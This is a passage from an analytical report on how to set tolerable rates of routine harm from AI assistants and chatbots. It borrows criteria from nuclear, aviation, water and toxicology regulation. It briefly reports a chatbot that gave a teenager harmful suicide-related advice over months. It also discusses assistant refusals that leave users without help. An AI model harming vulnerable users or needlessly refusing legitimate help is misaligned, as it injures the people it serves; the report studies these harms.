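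The 95% pass mark comes closest to a limit based on harm, because the institute at least started from what happens when a chatbot fails. Gray Swan's aim of nearly zero has a similar basis, since it accounts for repeated exposure. But neither organisation has shown how many people would be hurt at its chosen rate. EPA could start its ammonia calculation from the health of workers who had breathed a measured amount. The equivalent for crisis replies would be to compare outcomes for teenagers who received a hotline number with those for similar teenagers who did not.

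## What makes a rate of harm acceptable

Setting a limit based on harm requires an *acceptance criterion*, a rule for deciding how much harm is tolerable. Five are common: a ceiling on each person's risk, a comparison with the human or service that the system replaces, a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a balance of benefits against harms, and a refusal to tolerate certain harms, however rarely they occur. There are good arguments for all five, but each works poorly for some kinds of routine harm.

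### A ceiling on each person's risk

A ceiling limits the chance of harm that any one person has to bear, however much other people gain. A family living beside a nuclear plant should not have to accept a high risk of cancer just because the plant supplies a large city.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two objectives of this kind in 1986, as the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts:

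- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 died in an accident each year, the first ceiling would be 0.1% of that risk, or one in 2 million a year. The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure does not mark the point where harm begins. The goals are also not the sole basis for licensing a plant.

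An AI company that copied this method would have to choose the background risk carefully. People in a mental health crisis already have a high risk of suicide, so 0.1% of their background risk would be a looser limit for the users who most need protection. The company could avoid this by using the background risk of the general population.

Averages can also hide a high risk to a few people. The invented assistant's estimated 365 serious injuries a year amount to an average risk of about one in 27,000 per user (all figures for the assistant are illustrative). But if all the injuries fell on 1% of users, their risk would be about one in 270. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends assessing the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard or a young person.

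### A tiny risk across a billion users

*Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person is harmed, while *societal risk* is the total harm across everyone exposed. The NRC's advisers pointed out that the cancer objective concerns only individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people the plant affects.

Suppose a chatbot gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury each year. A service with a million users would then cause about one injury a year, and a service with a billion users about 1,000. A ceiling on individual risk treats the two services alike. This is defensible because no user is in more danger just because others use the same service. Capping each company's total injuries would also achieve little if the same billion people were spread across 100 companies. Still, 1,000 injuries justify much more preventive work than one.

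US rules for space launches limit the risk to each member of the public and to the public as a whole. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits, the individual limit is one in a million per launch and the collective limit is one in 10,000. A launch that exposed more than 100 people to the highest permitted individual risk would break the collective limit.

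Another option is to limit the total harm per unit of benefit. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, and an upper limit of ten. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for the same output. The NRC's final policy kept the comparison with other ways of generating electricity but not these figures. The equivalent for an assistant would be injuries per billion helpful answers, which would be fair to both large and small services, but a company would first have to work out which answers had helped.

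HSE uses "societal risk" more narrowly, for accidents that kill many people at once. It gives these extra weight because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This aversion is a reason to give disasters more weight, but not to ignore deaths that happen one at a time.

People also tend to accept more risk when they choose it. The launch rules allow an individual risk of one in 100,000 for operations staff, ten times the limit for the public. People choose to use an assistant, whereas job applicants rarely choose the tool that ranks them. But choice justifies a higher risk only if people understand the risk and can avoid it. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to a risk of delusion, and an employee may have to use whatever assistant their employer buys.

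### No worse than the human it replaces

The argument for comparing a system with a human is that people already live with human error. If a machine does the same job with less harm, keeping it out of use means more people die, even if the machine sometimes kills. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

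Driverless cars are a well-measured example. Waymo, a sister company of Google, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares 11 types of crash over the first 56.7 million of these miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

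An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 64 crashes serious enough that a person would typically have told the police, or about 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

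The human baseline was hard to construct even with good records. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS therefore kept only the crashes it judged a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in its data from Waymo and other companies.

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) criticizes the human-driver standard in its headline. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a self-driving car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. "No worse than a competent human" is therefore a stricter criterion than "no worse than the average human".

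AI developers have used other baselines, including their own earlier models and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can rise unnoticed. A company could make each model only slightly riskier than the last and pass the comparison every time.

### A companion chatbot at 3 a.m.

A driverless car replaces a driver, but it's much less clear what a companion chatbot replaces when a lonely user writes to it at 3 a.m. If the user would otherwise have lain awake alone, even a mediocre chatbot might be acceptable. A trained crisis line volunteer, who may well be awake at that hour, would be a far more demanding comparison. A friend might be asleep but would probably remember the conversation and call the next day.

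There are also no records of what friends say to each other at night, whereas IIHS researchers had records of 222 billion miles of human driving to compare with Waymo.

Comparing a chatbot with having nobody to talk to may also make the chatbot look better than it should over time. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person. If a chatbot gradually replaces a user's friends, it is part of the reason the user has nobody to call at 3 a.m.

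A person might also notice a pattern that a test of single replies would miss. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and instructions and mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

A sensible rule would hold a chatbot to the standard of a competent person in the role its company advertises. A product sold as emotional support would then have to handle a crisis at least as well as a trained volunteer. Comparing the chatbot with no help at all is still useful when deciding whether to withdraw it, because users may be better off with a chatbot that fails the higher standard than with nothing.

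### A lower average, but more injured children

Suppose one million of the invented assistant's users are under 18. An update cuts serious injuries from 365 a year to 200, but injuries to minors rise from 30 to 80. The average risk falls by 45%, while a minor's annual risk rises from about one in 33,000 to one in 12,500.

A comparison of averages would favour the update, and so would some established rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe the principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk may be acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much. Similarly, when a safety measure transfers risk from the same hazard to other people, HSE subtracts that risk from the measure's benefit. For example, a fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours.

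But an adult's safety does not compensate an injured child, and children are less able to judge the risk or stop using the product. HSE lists children among the victims whose deaths cause particular public concern. Still, a ban on any increase in risk to minors would go too far, because it would block an update that prevented injuries to 1,000 adults but injured one more teenager. A separate ceiling on risk to minors would allow small increases and stop large ones. The company might also avoid the trade-off by giving the update only to adults.

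### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard that specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a measure only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

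HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

The ALARP test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £3 million a year and prevents harm worth £2 million. Under an ordinary analysis, the company would not adopt it. Under ALARP, the company must adopt it unless a cost of one and a half times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed ratio, but considers that the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be to justify rejecting a safeguard.

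ALARP works well for services with a billion users. Developing a better crisis safeguard costs about the same for a large service as for a small one, although running it costs more. The safeguard prevents far more injuries at the larger service, so one whose cost would be disproportionate for 10,000 users may be compulsory for a billion. HSE doesn't consider whether an individual business can afford a measure, and even a practice that every company in an industry follows may fall short.

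The main weakness of ALARP is that a dangerous product could pass if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer. A ceiling on risk can prevent this. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP is most useful between two such levels.

ALARP is harder to apply to a product whose danger is part of its appeal. According to HSE, the regulator cannot reject a design that a business needs to achieve its essential purpose, and can only require the business to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such situations to be rare. But a companion chatbot's developer might argue that emotional attachment is the product, which would make it difficult to use ALARP against the attachment itself.

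The vagueness of such principles also causes political problems. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing a close relative of ALARP, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation protection rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman as saying that the change would remove ambiguity and leave dose limits as they were, although the agency also proposed higher dose limits for effluents. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), an expert from the group objects that workers and the public could receive more radiation just to save the industry money. Both could be right about the doses, because exposure can rise under an unchanged limit if nobody has to stay well below it.

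### Refusals that leave someone without help

An assistant can avoid giving false medical answers by refusing every medical question. Refusing does the company little harm, but it may delay urgent help for a user who asks about a possible overdose.

Under HSE's ALARP guidance, the "sacrifice" weighed against risk covers only what the duty-holder gives up. If an AI company applied that literally, it would not count users' losses from refusals as part of the sacrifice. It could still count them as a risk that the safety measure transfers to someone else, like the fumes from the workshop.

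A refusal leaves some users worse off than if the assistant did not exist, such as those who have come to rely on it or who take the refusal as a sign that their question was improper. Someone who immediately calls a doctor instead may be no worse off. So even if a company has no duty to help every stranger, a refusal should count as harmful if it leaves the user worse off than a competent reply would have and the company offers the assistant for that kind of question. By this standard, refusing to recommend a dose while giving the number of a poison helpline would usually cause no harm.

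Companies should count harmful refusals separately from harmful answers. Otherwise a company could meet a limit on one by increasing the other.

### When benefits outweigh harms

Doctors prescribe drugs with dangerous side effects because untreated illness can be worse. The same reasoning could justify an AI assistant that injures some people but helps many more. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its risks when they define acceptable harm. A criterion that ignored benefits could keep a life-saving product off the market.

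The comparison with medicine works best when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk. With an assistant, the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. If ten million users each save an hour a month, a calculation that values their time highly enough could outweigh any number of injuries, even though the time saved would not help the people injured.

Estimating the benefits is also difficult. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 that plants spend up to $1 million to avert each delayed cancer death and $5 million for each early death. They later worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions, and the NRC left its numerical cost-benefit guideline out of the final policy. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to AI because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price. For routine harms, companies could at least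 run trials that measure injuries avoided as well as injuries caused.

### Harms with no tolerated rate

For some harms, even a low permitted rate seems wrong. If a regulator allowed an image generator to produce one sexualised picture of a real child per million requests, the regulator would appear to license the abuse of that child. People who reject any permitted rate for such harms argue that no amount of convenience for others can justify the abuse.

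Few large services, though, can guarantee a rate of literally zero. Even at one failure per billion messages, the hypothetical assistant would fail 73 times a year. HSE says the only way to eliminate a workplace risk entirely is to stop the activity that creates it.

Stopping the activity is sometimes the right answer. For example, a company would lose very little of value by removing a feature that undresses people in photos. But it can't remove every conversation in which someone might hint at suicide, because people bring up their despair while asking about other things. In such cases, "no tolerated rate" makes more sense as a rule of conduct, under which the company investigates every known failure, fixes the cause and never treats a certain number of victims as a normal part of business.

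### Who decides

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools, to reduce risks until the remaining risk, or *residual risk*, is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act sets no numerical threshold and does not specify a criterion, so the provider makes the first judgement. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to affect minors or other vulnerable groups. This rule does not normally apply to general-purpose assistants.

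Leaving that decision to companies is unpopular among experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report what 166 experts told researchers from the OECD, Oxford and other institutions in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
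| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They were less sure how to justify a threshold. Cost-benefit analysis (0.59), expert opinion (0.63) and limits from other industries (0.61) received similar, moderate support. They were neutral about basing thresholds on the risks that people seem to accept in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also concerned advanced AI in general, not routine harm.

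The resistance to governments acting alone is a little surprising, since public agencies set the limits in nuclear power and aviation, though those agencies also take advice. The NRC's expert advisers drafted trial goals in 1980, and the agency tested a revised version for two years before adopting the final policy. The advisers described choosing the safety criteria as a mainly social and political task.

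That description suggests a division of labour. Engineers and epidemiologists can estimate how many people an assistant injures, but their expertise doesn't help them judge how many injuries are worth accepting. A panel that includes users, parents and people who have been harmed can better advise on that, and a public authority should make the final decision because it has the power to enforce it. Some of the experts doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge to contribute, but people don't need to understand neural networks to have a view on whether 365 injuries are too many.

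### One assistant, five criteria

Suppose a little more is known about the invented assistant and its 365 serious injuries a year. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Criterion | Further assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.1% of background risk | One person in 100 suffers a serious injury from other causes each year, so the ceiling is 100 injuries among 10 million users | Unacceptable |
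| No worse than the service replaced | Telephone advisers answering the same questions would have caused 500 injuries | Acceptable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | A new safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent 150 injuries, valued at $100,000 each | Unacceptable until the company adds the safeguard |
| Benefits outweigh harms | The assistant prevents 1,000 serious injuries by sending people to a doctor sooner | Acceptable |
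| No tolerated rate for children | Twenty of the injured are under 18 | Unacceptable |

The safeguard costs a third more than the $15 million of harm it prevents. That is hard to call grossly disproportionate, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still reject the safeguard.

Adding the safeguard would reduce the injuries to 215 a year, still more than twice the ceiling. If the company withdrew the assistant to comply, 1,000 other people would be injured, a net increase of 785. Someone who cares only about the total would keep the service running. A defender of the ceiling could reply that the 215 injured people gain nothing when the assistant prevents injuries to others, and that the company should first restrict the uses that injure them. More data could show whether such restrictions would work, but not how to weigh one group's injuries against the other's.

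## Deriving a limit from an acceptable level of harm

An acceptance criterion usually concerns how many people get hurt, but a company can control injuries only through its assistant's replies. Someone therefore has to convert a tolerable number of injuries into a tolerable harm rate. They can work back from the injuries, model the expected harm, or find the level of use at which harm appears. All three methods need numbers that nobody has measured yet, so experts may have to estimate them.

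### Working back from injuries

Suppose a public authority decides that the invented assistant may cause at most one serious injury per million users a year, and that one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to such an injury. (All figures for the assistant are illustrative.) The limit follows in three steps:

1. One injury per million users allows 1,000 harmful replies per million users a year.
2. That is one harmful reply per 1,000 users a year.
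3. A thousand users send 7.3 million messages a year, so the limit is one harmful reply in 7.3 million messages.

Across all 10 million users, this allows 10 serious injuries and 10,000 harmful replies a year. The assistant gives 365,000 a year, so the company would have to cut its rate of harmful replies by a factor of about 37.

Koessler and colleagues reviewed other industries and found that many regulators use one in a million as the annual limit on one person's risk of death, so applying that figure to injuries is strict. The ceiling in the earlier comparison of criteria allowed ten times as many injuries and would give a limit ten times as high. We can't tell from the arithmetic which ceiling is right.

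The calculation needs two pieces of data: how many messages people send, and how often a harmful reply injures someone. The company has the first in its records. The second is the weak point. If harmful replies injure people ten times as often, the limit has to be ten times stricter:

| Harmful replies that lead to a serious injury | Limit | Harmful replies allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 73 million messages | 1,000 |
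| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7.3 million messages | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 messages | 100,000 |

The assistant's present rate of one in 200,000 exceeds all three limits, and it would pass only if fewer than one harmful reply in 36,500 led to an injury. The company therefore knows that it must improve, even if it can't say by how much without knowing how often harmful replies lead to injury.

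The share of harmful replies that lead to injury also depends on who labels the replies. If a stricter reviewer labels twice as many replies harmful and the injuries stay the same, only one harmful reply in 2,000 leads to an injury, and the limit doubles to one in 3.65 million. A company that derives its limit from one reviewer's labels and then counts failures using another's will get a meaningless result.

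### Precedents from Concorde and drinking water

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from a calculation of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents were occurring about once per million flight-hours, and the authority roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, so it concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the total, one per billion flight-hours.

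Two of these three inputs were rough guesses. The FAA keeps the resulting figure because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better reason than the original derivation. It also warns that meeting the number isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen, and it doesn't apply the number to faults that could cause a catastrophe by themselves. An AI company could adopt the same rule. If it knows of a question that reliably produces a dangerous answer, it should fix the answer even if few people ask the question.

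The division by 100 matters for assistants too, because several kinds of failure can injure people. If the company split its 10 injuries equally among five kinds, each would have a limit of one in 36.5 million messages. Koessler and colleagues say that a limit covering fewer kinds of accident should generally be stricter. US launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million.

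Water engineers derive their limits from illness rather than accidents. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) sets a tolerable amount of disease because treated drinking water can never be entirely free of risk, as its *A3.4 Defining the health outcome target* acknowledges. It measures disease in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The target is a millionth of a DALY per person per year, or about 32 seconds of healthy life.

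NHMRC's *A3.3 QMRA framework for the calculation of log₁₀ reduction values (LRVs)* lists the data needed to turn this target into a requirement for a treatment plant: how many pathogens the source water contains, how much water people drink, how easily the pathogens infect them, and how often infection leads to illness or death. Engineers use these data to calculate what share of the pathogens the plant must remove, which is larger when the source water contains more of them.

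For an assistant, the equivalent of a dirty river is a large number of users in distress. Suppose 100,000 messages a day show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the whole allowance of 10,000 harmful replies a year is reserved for these messages. The safeguard may then fail on one in 3,650 of them, a success rate of 99.97%. With a tenth as many such messages, it could fail on one in 365. A company could derive a pass mark for crisis replies from an acceptable level of harm this way. The result isn't directly comparable with Common Sense Media's 95%, because a reply without a hotline number may be much less dangerous than a typical harmful reply.

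### Expected-harm models

Working back from an acceptable level of harm takes the total harm as given, whereas an expected-harm model estimates it from what an AI system can do. Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, so they can find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

For dangers that existed before AI, they would usually count only the *marginal risk*, the increase that AI causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

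Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turned the idea into a formula. For each route to harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

For each route, they calculate this with and without AI and subtract the second result from the first. They add up the differences and adjust the total for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can misuse a model that is free to download, while a developer can vet the customers of a restricted one.

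For cybercrime, they started from an estimate that attacks without AI cost the world $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. About 73% of the increase would come from high-volume, low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware. The $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53 applies to single incidents, so a model could add many times that sum each year without any one attack reaching it.

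That result only weakly supports the case for limiting routine harm. Anterola and colleagues chose the split between small and large attacks so that the parts added up to $500 billion, and the true total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. If defenders prevented three quarters of the added harm from small attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

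Under the proposed threshold, a developer would have to add safeguards once a model can sometimes complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. The harm model helps explain why that ability matters, but the threshold doesn't depend on it or on the dollar figures.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not derive a numerical limit. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people each would kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but there are no past attacks to check the estimates against. There is also no test that covers every stage of an attack, is hard enough for current models and has been validated across companies. The researchers therefore specify what a threshold would need but do not set its value.

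### The same formula for small, frequent harms

The formula has the opposite problem with routine harm, where events are plentiful but people disagree about the baseline and how bad each event is.

Suppose users ask the invented assistant 100 million medical questions a year. It gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in 10,000, and one wrong answer in 100 injures someone:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 100 injuries a year

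The company can count the questions, and doctors can estimate the error rate, although they would have to check about 100,000 answers to find ten dangerous ones. To calculate the marginal harm, the company must also know how many of the same users would have come to harm by searching the web or guessing. If that baseline is 60, the assistant adds 40 injuries, but if it is 120, the assistant prevents 20. A moderate error in the baseline can therefore make a harmful product look beneficial. The best way to measure the baseline is a trial in which some people use the assistant and others use whatever they would have used without it.

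A company can also choose a baseline that makes its product look safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the risk from competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The same could happen with companion chatbots if every company compared its product with the worst one its users might otherwise choose.

Severity is harder to weigh for smaller harms. Suppose the assistant also gives a million needlessly alarming answers a year, and each causes someone a day of worry. If a day of worry counts as a thousandth of a serious injury, these answers are equivalent to 1,000 injuries, ten times the harm from the wrong answers, but if it counts as a hundred-thousandth, they are equivalent to only 10. Both weights are defensible, and counting events can't show which is right. A company should therefore publish the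 number of events at each level of severity before combining them, so that others can apply their own weights.

### The dose at which harm appears

To find a starting point for a limit, toxicologists compare groups with different exposures. The older method uses the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers found no evidence of harm. EPA started from a NOAEL when it set its limit for ammonia.

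"No observed effect" doesn't mean "no effect", and small studies overlook more. Suppose researchers assign people to use a companion chatbot for different lengths of time each day for a year, and then count how many have become dependent on it:

| Daily use | Share who become dependent |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 8% |
| 60 minutes | 12% |
| 120 minutes | 20% |

These figures are invented, and the 5% with no assigned use represents people who would score as dependent anyway. With 100 people in each group, only the 120-minute group differs from the group with no assigned use by more than chance could easily explain, so the NOAEL is 60 minutes. With 2,000 people in each group, the difference at 30 minutes is also clear, and the NOAEL falls to 15 minutes. The chatbot is equally harmful in both studies, but the smaller study gives a limit four times as high. At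 that 60-minute limit, seven more people in every 100 become dependent than with no assigned use.

This is the main reason why More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, prefer the *benchmark dose*. Their guidance for the European Food Safety Authority estimates that the average effect at the NOAEL is close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes such as having a tumour, and 5% for continuous ones such as body weight. To find a benchmark dose, researchers:

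1. choose a small but meaningful increase in harm over the comparison group
2. fit curves to the results from all the doses and average them, because nobody knows the curve's true shape
3. read off the dose that produces the chosen increase
4. take the lower end of the range of uncertainty around that dose as the starting point for a limit

For an increase of five percentage points in the invented trial, the benchmark dose is about 45 minutes. The lower end of its range might be 40 minutes in the large study and 20 in the small one. Weak evidence now leads to a stricter limit, which gives a company a reason to pay for a better study. Very poor data can still produce a range too wide to use.

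Toxicologists then divide the starting point to allow for remaining uncertainty. The starting point still allows five extra cases in 100, which is too many to accept. If any amount of use carried some risk of dependence, and that risk rose in proportion to use, holding it to one extra case in a million would limit people to about a twentieth of a second a day. For such a harm, people would have to accept a higher rate, make the chatbot less harmful per minute or do without it.

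### What a dose study of AI would need

More and colleagues suggest that their method could work outside toxicology if harm rises steadily with the dose and researchers define the effect as a change from the background level. Applying it to AI would require a defined outcome (such as a score on a dependence questionnaire), a measured amount of use, and a comparison group to show how often the outcome occurs anyway.

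Kirk and colleagues came close to this in the trials described earlier. Their "dose" was how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, rather than how long people spent with it. This may be a more useful measure, since a company can change how its chatbot behaves without limiting how much people use it. They also found that a single exposure can mislead, because the versions that sought a relationship appealed to people immediately but lost appeal over time relative to more distant versions, which people warmed to.

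However, attachment in these trials was highest at a moderate dose, so two different doses could produce the same level of attachment, and a company could reduce attachment by making its chatbot clingier. Researchers could fit only the rising part of the curve, but they would first need to check that the strongest dose didn't cause some other harm.

Dose studies are best suited to common outcomes such as loneliness or dependence. The hypothetical assistant seriously injures about one user in 27,000 each year, so a year-long trial with 27,000 users would produce only about one injury on average. It would also be wrong to give people in a crisis replies that researchers expect to harm them. For rare injuries, it is more practical to start with a tolerable number of injuries and work back to a limit.

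### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When no data exist, companies can ask experts. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy.

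On average, the experts estimated a 12.8% chance that false or misleading information would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe these answers as beliefs, not measured frequencies. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes.

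The scale is too coarse to set a limit on routine harm because it puts anything from 1 to 99 casualties at the same level. The procedure could work better with a narrower question, such as how many of 1,000 harmful replies of a given type lead to a serious injury within a month. Experts could read real examples before answering, and researchers could later check their estimates by following up a sample of users, which is impossible for attacks that have never happened.

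Companies have an incentive to find experts who will give low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into steps and asking different people about each one. For a false medical answer, one group could estimate how often users believe it, another how often they act on it, and a third how often the action injures them. No group would then know what limit its answer implied.

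A good procedure won't remove honest disagreement among experts. If half of them think that one harmful reply in 100 causes an injury and the other half think one in 10,000 does, their limits will differ by a factor of 100. Averaging the two limits would hide how uncertain the evidence is, so the company should publish both and explain which one it used.

### Harms that have no common unit

A serious objection to all of these methods is that some harms can't be converted into injuries or lost years of life. A woman whose photo someone has sexualised has lost some of her dignity, and a teenager who can't get through an evening without a chatbot has lost some independence, but neither is necessarily ill.

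Saeri and colleagues faced this difficulty in their Delphi study, where they had to place democratic collapse on the same scale as deaths. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts named the risks that most concerned them, but 20th in their severity ratings. The difference may be partly because everyone could name any risk as a concern, while only specialists rated its severity. But Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the scale may have missed something the experts cared about.

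The objection holds for a single total, but a company can set a separate limit for each harm in its own unit. It could limit the number of qualified applicants per million who miss a shortlist because of their sex, or the share of users who have tried to cut down on a chatbot and failed. These limits require counting the people affected, but not putting a value on what each has lost. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should develop measures for harms such as discrimination instead of neglecting them because deaths are easier to count.

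The drawback of separate limits is that they lack a common unit, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. A company that can afford either better crisis replies or a fairer hiring tool, but not both, has no formula for choosing between them. It would have to choose openly and defend its choice to the people affected, whereas a conversion rate between humiliation and broken bones would hide the same judgement in a calculation.

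## Safety margins for ongoing exposure

The limit of one harmful reply in 7.3 million messages would keep the invented assistant to one serious injury per million users a year only if the estimates behind it are right. Harmful replies may be more common in real use than in the company's tests, and they may injure some users far more easily than others. A safety margin allows for these possibilities by making the limit stricter than the best estimate requires.

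AI safety assessments often lack a safety margin. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. Whether that gap is wide enough depends on how precise the score is. If the score came from nine failures in 50 test cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), AI safety benchmarks typically report single figures without a range and make no allowance for differences between the test and real use.

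A larger test would narrow the range, but its results would still have to be extrapolated to deployment. Toxicologists face the same problem when they have data on rats and need a limit for people, so they divide the limit for rats by uncertainty factors.

### How toxicologists arrived at 100

Toxicologists use a separate factor for each gap between their study and the people they want to protect. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, set out the defaults that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has used since October 2026:

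| Gap in the evidence | Default factor |
|---|---|
| From animals to humans | 10 |
| From average to sensitive people | 10 |
| From a study of about 90 days to long-term exposure | 2 |
| Missing studies, such as none on reproduction | None; experts choose case by case |

The factor of 100 was proposed before it was divided into two tens. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* recounts that Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed it in 1954. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, call the number arbitrary. It was originally also meant to cover the chance that several food additives would strengthen one another's effects, but regulators dropped that purpose when they later explained the 100 as 10 × 10.

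Scientists have since divided each factor of ten into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly the body reacts to it. A measurement for a particular chemical can replace part of the default. But the toxicologist who first proposed values for these parts chose them to fit the existing factor of 100, so that regulators would not have to reassess every chemical.

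### How well the factor of 10 holds up

Martin and colleagues compared the defaults with the available data and concluded that they are adequate for many chemicals but far from a worst case. In one study of 61 cancer drugs, the dose that killed 10% of mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate for 37% of the drugs. For dogs the figure was 3%. (Patients with advanced cancer are a poor guide to the general public, so these figures are rough.)

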